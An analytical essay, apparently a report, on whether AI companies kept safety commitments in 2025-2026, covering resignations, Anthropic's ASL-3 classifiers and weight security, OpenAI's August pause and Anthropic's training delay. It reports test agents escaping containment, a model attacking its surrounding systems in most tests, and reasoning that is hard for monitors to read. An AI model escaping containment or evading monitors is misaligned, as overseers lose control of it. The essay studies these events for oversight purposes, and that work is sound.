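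The research scientist Alex Turner accused his employer, Google, of abandoning a commitment. The commitment concerned military use, so it was outside Google's safety framework, which covers dangerous capabilities. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The same year Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

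Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes in detail his attempts to make Google keep these promises while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Senior managers assured him that Google's leaders would never sign such a deal. Turner doubted this and wrote a 25-page proposal with limits on autonomous weapons and mass profiling. A review body would advise on each contract, and a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would disclose any cases where executives overruled it. To make the proposal easier to accept, he gave the cloud business two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

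On 1 April 2026 Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy officials evaluate the proposal. When neither replied, Turner reminded them, and one referred him to more junior staff, who liked the idea but said he would not hear back for months. He told them the deal might come much sooner and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but again got no reply. At the end of April the press reported that Google had signed the deal. Turner says the contract states only that the military "should not" use the model in certain ways, which he regards as unenforceable. He resigned. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees have publicly given the same reason for leaving.

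In February 2025, before Google signed the contract, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of a new version of the company's principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. The contract therefore did not breach the principles in force when Google signed it. Under the new version, the company considers whether benefits substantially outweigh harms. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner objects that nobody can violate a principle that amounts to "I'll decide when I see it."

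The 2018 pledge is harder for Google to get around, because nobody had rewritten it. Turner argues that selling an unrestricted model to a military that wants autonomous weapons amounts to supporting those weapons. He also anticipates the defence that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. As with OpenAI's disputed line on misalignment, the charge depends on how one reads a few words. The sequence is still clear evidence of drift, because Google banned a use, removed the ban, and 14 months later signed a contract that the old principles would at least have made very hard to justify.

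Turner's account is one-sided, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of other people. He acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its internal checks sometimes worked. The officials may also have had a legitimate reason for their silence. But his story shows how sincere assurances can fail, because the managers who told him not to worry may have believed what they said but were predicting a decision that someone else would make.

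Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not let them influence answers, but Hitzig expected it to break its promises. Tech Brew quotes her warning that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her argument may be right, but it is a prediction, not a report that OpenAI had already broken them.

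### What leavers cannot say

Most employees who leave say little publicly about why, and many have ordinary reasons. Fortune (2026) attributes a run of departures from Google DeepMind to generous offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Those who publish a warning are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, and each saw only part of the company. A researcher on one team may not know why executives refused another team's request.

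The attention a resignation gets is also a poor guide to how much the person knows. Sharma's letter reached about 1 million views in two days, according to Fortune, and Coxon's post passed 115 million in about a day. But Turner's long essay gives readers far more to check, including dates, documents and the names of the people he approached.

Confidentiality hides much of the detail that would settle whether a company broke a promise. In a footnote to his letter, Sharma mentions two internal documents in which he discussed the pressures at greater length, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He says he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. Turner also left out the details of his lunch with Dean. So a vague resignation letter doesn't show that its author knew of nothing worse, but we also can't assume that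 the undisclosed documents contain proof.

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, apologized, said the company had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to fix the agreements. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, except where it bound both sides.

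Because of these agreements, silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied. When people asked William Saunders why he had left the Superalignment team in February 2024, he answered "no comment", which could have reflected the agreement or discretion. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and severe critic of OpenAI, adds that as of July 2025 the company could still stop former employees from selling their vested equity. An employee who wants to sell might stay quiet for that reason alone.

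Equity can also make a statement more believable. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving and had nothing to gain from the company's share price. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI too.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Staff who stay have reasons to think well of their employer. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, and its staff would share in that wealth. They also have friends at the company and years of work to justify. Unwelcome statements from current employees therefore deserve extra weight.

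Two Anthropic safety leaders responded within about a day of Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the company's pause commitment in 2023 and now leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to control superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

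Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's description of what people inside the companies believe. This makes it hard to dismiss the warnings as complaints from a few unhappy former employees, or the companies' talk of danger as marketing. But neither said that Anthropic had broken its safety policy. Anthropic has always said that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee probably takes much less personal risk by repeating this than by accusing the company of a breach.

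Coxon's departure also complicates Hirschman's warning about exit, because it gave his colleagues Hubinger, Marks and Benton an occasion to speak. Hirschman came to accept that this could happen. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, he described how the flight of thousands of citizens encouraged others to stay and protest. AI staff had already spoken together in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of several leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

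### Whether to stay or leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published a letter to AI researchers in the newsletter Transformer under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that for years he had played down the danger of his own research, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing it. He asked those who stayed to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the companies' work, and said he was not judging them.

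Bengio grants that staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in the outcome, because the letter invites readers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. His argument could still be right, but a researcher should ask what they could achieve at a nonprofit without access to the most powerful models.

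The usual case for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. There is evidence that staff who stay can do some good. Researchers inside Anthropic built the protections against misuse that its policy required, which no outsider could have done. Turner's experience weakens the case for staying. He asks what "a seat at the table" is worth if the people who hold it could not obtain one binding restriction in the Pentagon contract.

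Influence depends partly on who is prepared to leave. Turner judged that Google could ignore a hundred departing engineers but not a few people who were very hard to replace, so he concentrated on Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that Google employees' signatures made some officials more wary of relying on the company. Public dissent had some effect but did not stop the deal. Because the deal went ahead, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign over it, but he cannot know.

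Benton chose a course between the two by leaving to join METR, whose staff can criticize a company without depending on it for salaries or promotion. This keeps his knowledge in use, and it could ease Hirschman's problem if enough departing staff do the same. But METR still needs companies to give it access and people inside them to answer its questions honestly, so it would be worse off if everyone who cared about safety took Bengio's advice.

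Hirschman also saw why people might stay too long. A railway customer who switches to lorries escapes the bad service, but an official who resigns from a government cannot escape its wars, and an AI researcher who resigns is still exposed to whatever the company builds. Hirschman thought that when people could not escape the harm by leaving, the worse things became, the more strongly they would believe they had to stay to prevent something worse. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, of a similar mood among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

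An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave. But such a plan is time-inconsistent, like a company's promise to pause. The employee makes it when it requires no sacrifice, and may have far more equity and closer friends at the company by the time it applies. Dean signed the weapons pledge in 2018 and stayed at Google for more than three months after the Pentagon deal. He left in August 2026 to found a start-up, and nothing public indicates that he left because of the deal.

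## Costly commitments that held

AI companies have sometimes built expensive safeguards or stopped work on a model, even though many of the staff who resigned from them in 2026 described them as too rushed to be careful. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November 2026. A written policy influenced the first decision most and the last one least, which Anthropic made nine months after dropping its pause commitment.

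### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to be released under the older safeguards, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to protect its next top model at Level 3 and began preparing before it knew whether this was required. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found its performance different in kind from anything they had tested before.

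The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Staff sorted uses of the model into forbidden ones, legitimate ones close to the forbidden ones, and plainly harmless ones. They generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker would need answers to a long series of questions. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably, and accepted that someone might still extract a single well-known fact.

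Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and ran slower, more accurate checks on finished conversations. When staff learned of a new jailbreak, they could generate many similar attacks and retrain a classifier on them, a process they expected to take days or weeks.

Anthropic combined more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, a thief who had already broken in would need more than nine days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

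Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate. It also accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and it had to vet customers who asked for exemptions. The commitment held, but with exceptions. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold that called for them also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard eight days before the release, and in 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers.

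### How a written goal moved other departments

Karnofsky, who was advising the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, says Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like its policy. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update the classifiers and those systems together. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partner companies that also offer Claude to apply the same rules.

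The people needed to make the model hard to jailbreak had different managers and priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, some would have ignored the problem, and the model would have remained easy to jailbreak because many parts had to work at once. The policy gave them a common standard. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might affect the policy and met regularly with the departments involved.

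His account of security is less favourable. A written goal can make an organization work hard on something that isn't the best thing to work on. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and protect its weights better, but he worries that it drew attention away from the many small, dull fixes that make a company harder to attack in general. He is also unsure whether resisting jailbreaks in this one area deserved so much effort.

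Anthropic probably would have built some of these defences anyway, since its leaders had long worried about biological weapons. But other pressures were weak in May 2025. SB 53 was not yet law, no public incident had forced the company to act, and outsiders could hardly have known if it had decided that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Karnofsky has some interest in crediting a policy he helped design, but he credited it in an essay explaining why much of it should be dropped, and he described specific tasks that colleagues could dispute.

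The policy's default also mattered. Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 proactive and said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. But it had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold either, so under its own policy it had little choice but to apply ASL-3 if it wanted to release the model. The planned launch also gave every department a deadline.

### Which work OpenAI stopped in August 2026

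OpenAI's pause had two triggers a few weeks apart. The first was the Hugging Face breach in July, which OpenAI learned of only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The second came on the night of 6 August, when staff concluded from tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, that they could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

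OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time, though people often spoke of a single pause. The stopped work included some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes.

| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | Case by case, under new controls |
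| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | After the breach | Two weeks later, on a smaller scale |
| Any internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | 7 August | As each project met the controls; many had not by 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | By 18 August | 28 August |
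| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI did not announce when it first held back the largest run, so outsiders know only that the delay lasted at least ten days. It never stopped all development, and it moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first.

During these weeks OpenAI isolated the environments where models run code and cut riskier work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered the training and internal use it considered most dangerous but not every run in which a model used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the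 work.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says that most users could ask for defensive work, such as a security review of their code, but not for working attacks. OpenAI reserved the most advanced abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give trusted defenders access later.

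In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. Staff also built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

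These results suggest that the extra work improved the model, but OpenAI ran the tests and decided when the answers were good enough. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) points to a remaining weakness: OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than before, yet it relied partly on monitors that read this reasoning to catch a model acting against instructions.

### Whether the framework caused the pause

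The breach alone would probably have caused the first two stoppages in the table. The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to pause training after an incident, and the company had an obvious practical reason to stop. Its models had just escaped from a test environment, so it risked another break-in if it continued before repairing its systems.

Astra's possible Critical rating probably led OpenAI to take precautions beyond its general response to the breach. After the breach, OpenAI required the new monitoring for training and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement, for Astra alone, to all tool use. It also applied its strictest security to Astra and other models built for cybersecurity work. OpenAI had experienced the same breach in both cases, so the breach is less likely to explain the extra precautions for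 Astra.

The framework defined the danger before staff encountered it and made a pause the expected response, though OpenAI might have reacted to such strong test results even without a written threshold. By August the framework also had some legal force under SB 53, which a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating in February. OpenAI did not cite the law as a reason in any of its announcements, though a company would have little to gain by doing so.

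The halt that the framework required was also less strict than it sounds, because it had to last only until OpenAI specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI listed new safeguards on the same day it disclosed the possible rating, then stopped only the work that did not meet them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, considers this consistent with the framework. That is correct if specifying safeguards is enough, but some readers may have expected the halt to last until the safeguards were working everywhere.

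In February, when GPT-5.3-Codex activated the framework's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI chose the reading that let it release the model on time. Six months later, under the same text, it accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then the risk was more serious, and OpenAI had also seen its containment fail. Constantin counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

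Staff at several AI companies had asked for ways to slow development in their July letter, before the public learned of the breach. OpenAI's response, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Public pressure and staff opinion may have made the August decision easier, but this response suggests they had not been enough on their own. The government does not seem to have forced the decision either. A White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay the release.

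OpenAI soon held back another model. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Withdrawing a model just before launch can embarrass a company more than quietly slowing its development. The withdrawal also makes it harder to dismiss the August pause as a single gesture after a scandal. But the scandal was only two months old and the framework applied to both models, so the second decision does little to separate the scandal's influence from the framework's.

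### Anthropic's six-week delay

When OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic saw no need to follow, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei, its chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

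On 30 November he announced that his own company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models, many of them to alignment projects. Existing models remained available to customers.

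No published promise seems to have required any of this. Under the policy in force since February, Anthropic promised a delay only if it was clearly ahead or its competitors were all careful. The first condition is hard to meet if, as Amodei wrote, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presented the decision as a choice to require "a higher standard of alignment and security", and did not mention the policy in the paragraph announcing it.

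Amodei also ruled out an incident as the cause. The remaining explanations are his own judgement and the pressure on him, which are hard to separate. His September essay appeared within a week of Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic, and every major AI company had reported cyber incidents over the summer. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the November announcement, though Anthropic may have made its decision earlier. These events could have changed his mind, so they don't show that he was insincere.

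A visible sacrifice can also benefit the company that makes it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He thinks this pushes rivals to copy the practice. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is a poor measure of the cost, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm.

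Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, warned in September that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company led the race and prepared to go public. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its position, but that suspicion fits the November delay less well because the delay applied only to Anthropic.

### How much the delay slows AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, modelled the effect of a six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

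A six-week delay to a big training run can slow progress by only a few days, because the rest of the work continues. Researchers can go on testing ideas and improving existing models with the AI tools they already have, then use what they learn in the big run. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" compared with the gap between companies. That comparison fairly describes Anthropic's commercial risk, but the delay gives the world very little extra time.

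However, the estimate does not measure whether the delay achieves its main stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems before the new weights exist, the benefit could be large even if the delay barely postpones dangerous AI. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which protections were missing in November and whether they were ready in January.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps doing it as AI takes over more of the research. In that case, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence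 by 37 days. The gain is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures all depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but a far larger effect would be surprising. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own version is at most a quarter as long. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85.

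In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outside evaluators who recently began working with Anthropic have roughly the access of an employee, and they might be able to check whether the company had really planned to start pretraining in November. In early December, the delay still had weeks to run, so nobody could yet know whether Anthropic would keep to it.

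Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The November delay is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a binding promise, but much weaker evidence that the company would do so for longer or if it had to sacrifice more.

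### The conditions that helped

The table compares the three cases on conditions that might make a company more likely to act.

| | ASL-3 safeguards | OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule in advance | Yes | For Astra's rating, but not for the response to the breach | None that clearly applied |
| Achievable target | Yes, though difficult | Yes, mostly known security work | Probably; Anthropic set the standard itself |
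| Named owner | Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive |
| Deadline | Launch of Opus 4 | None announced | January, at the earliest |
| Recent scare | No | Yes | Not the cause, according to Amodei |
| Cost | Staff time, extra computing, some blocked customers | Weeks of delay and more computing for monitoring | Six weeks' delay to one run; more than 100 staff moved |

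All three decisions required a bearable sacrifice and had a target that staff could expect to reach within months. The commitments that failed often lacked one or both of these features. Anthropic's staff saw no plausible way to meet the ASL-4 security standard in time, and OpenAI's compute pledge competed with its products for compute every quarter.

But a commitment can clearly fail even when it is easy to keep. xAI could have added a few lines about honesty to the instructions for Grok 4 Fast with almost no effort, but it released the model without them. The difference may be that nobody at xAI had the job of comparing the model with the framework, while Anthropic had an officer who followed the ASL-3 work across departments. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly similarly found that diversity programmes worked better where an employer had made someone responsible for progress.

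A scare seems to substitute for some of the other conditions. One got OpenAI to stop work at once, without a deadline and partly without a rule. But a company cannot plan to have a scare, and the effect may fade as people forget it. NASA grounded the shuttle and reformed its safety offices after Challenger, but budget pressure later returned. Unlike a scare, a written rule can work before anything goes wrong, as it did for Opus 4.

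In these cases, a public deadline seems to matter less than a decision the company cannot avoid. Anthropic had no fixed date for ASL-3, but it wanted to release Opus 4 and its policy blocked the release. OpenAI likewise wanted to release Astra. In both cases staff could make the release possible by finishing the safeguards, which is how the designers of these policies had hoped a threatened pause would work. OpenAI's compute pledge gave its executives no such reason to act, because they could release every product without delivering the promised chips.

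Three cases cannot show which of these conditions is necessary, especially since they come from two companies and stand out because the companies acted. They also don't test the hardest part of the 2023 pause commitment, Anthropic's promise to stop for as long as its safeguards took, even if that meant years. In 2025 and 2026, both companies stopped or slowed work to finish jobs they expected to complete fairly soon, and they kept control over when to resume.
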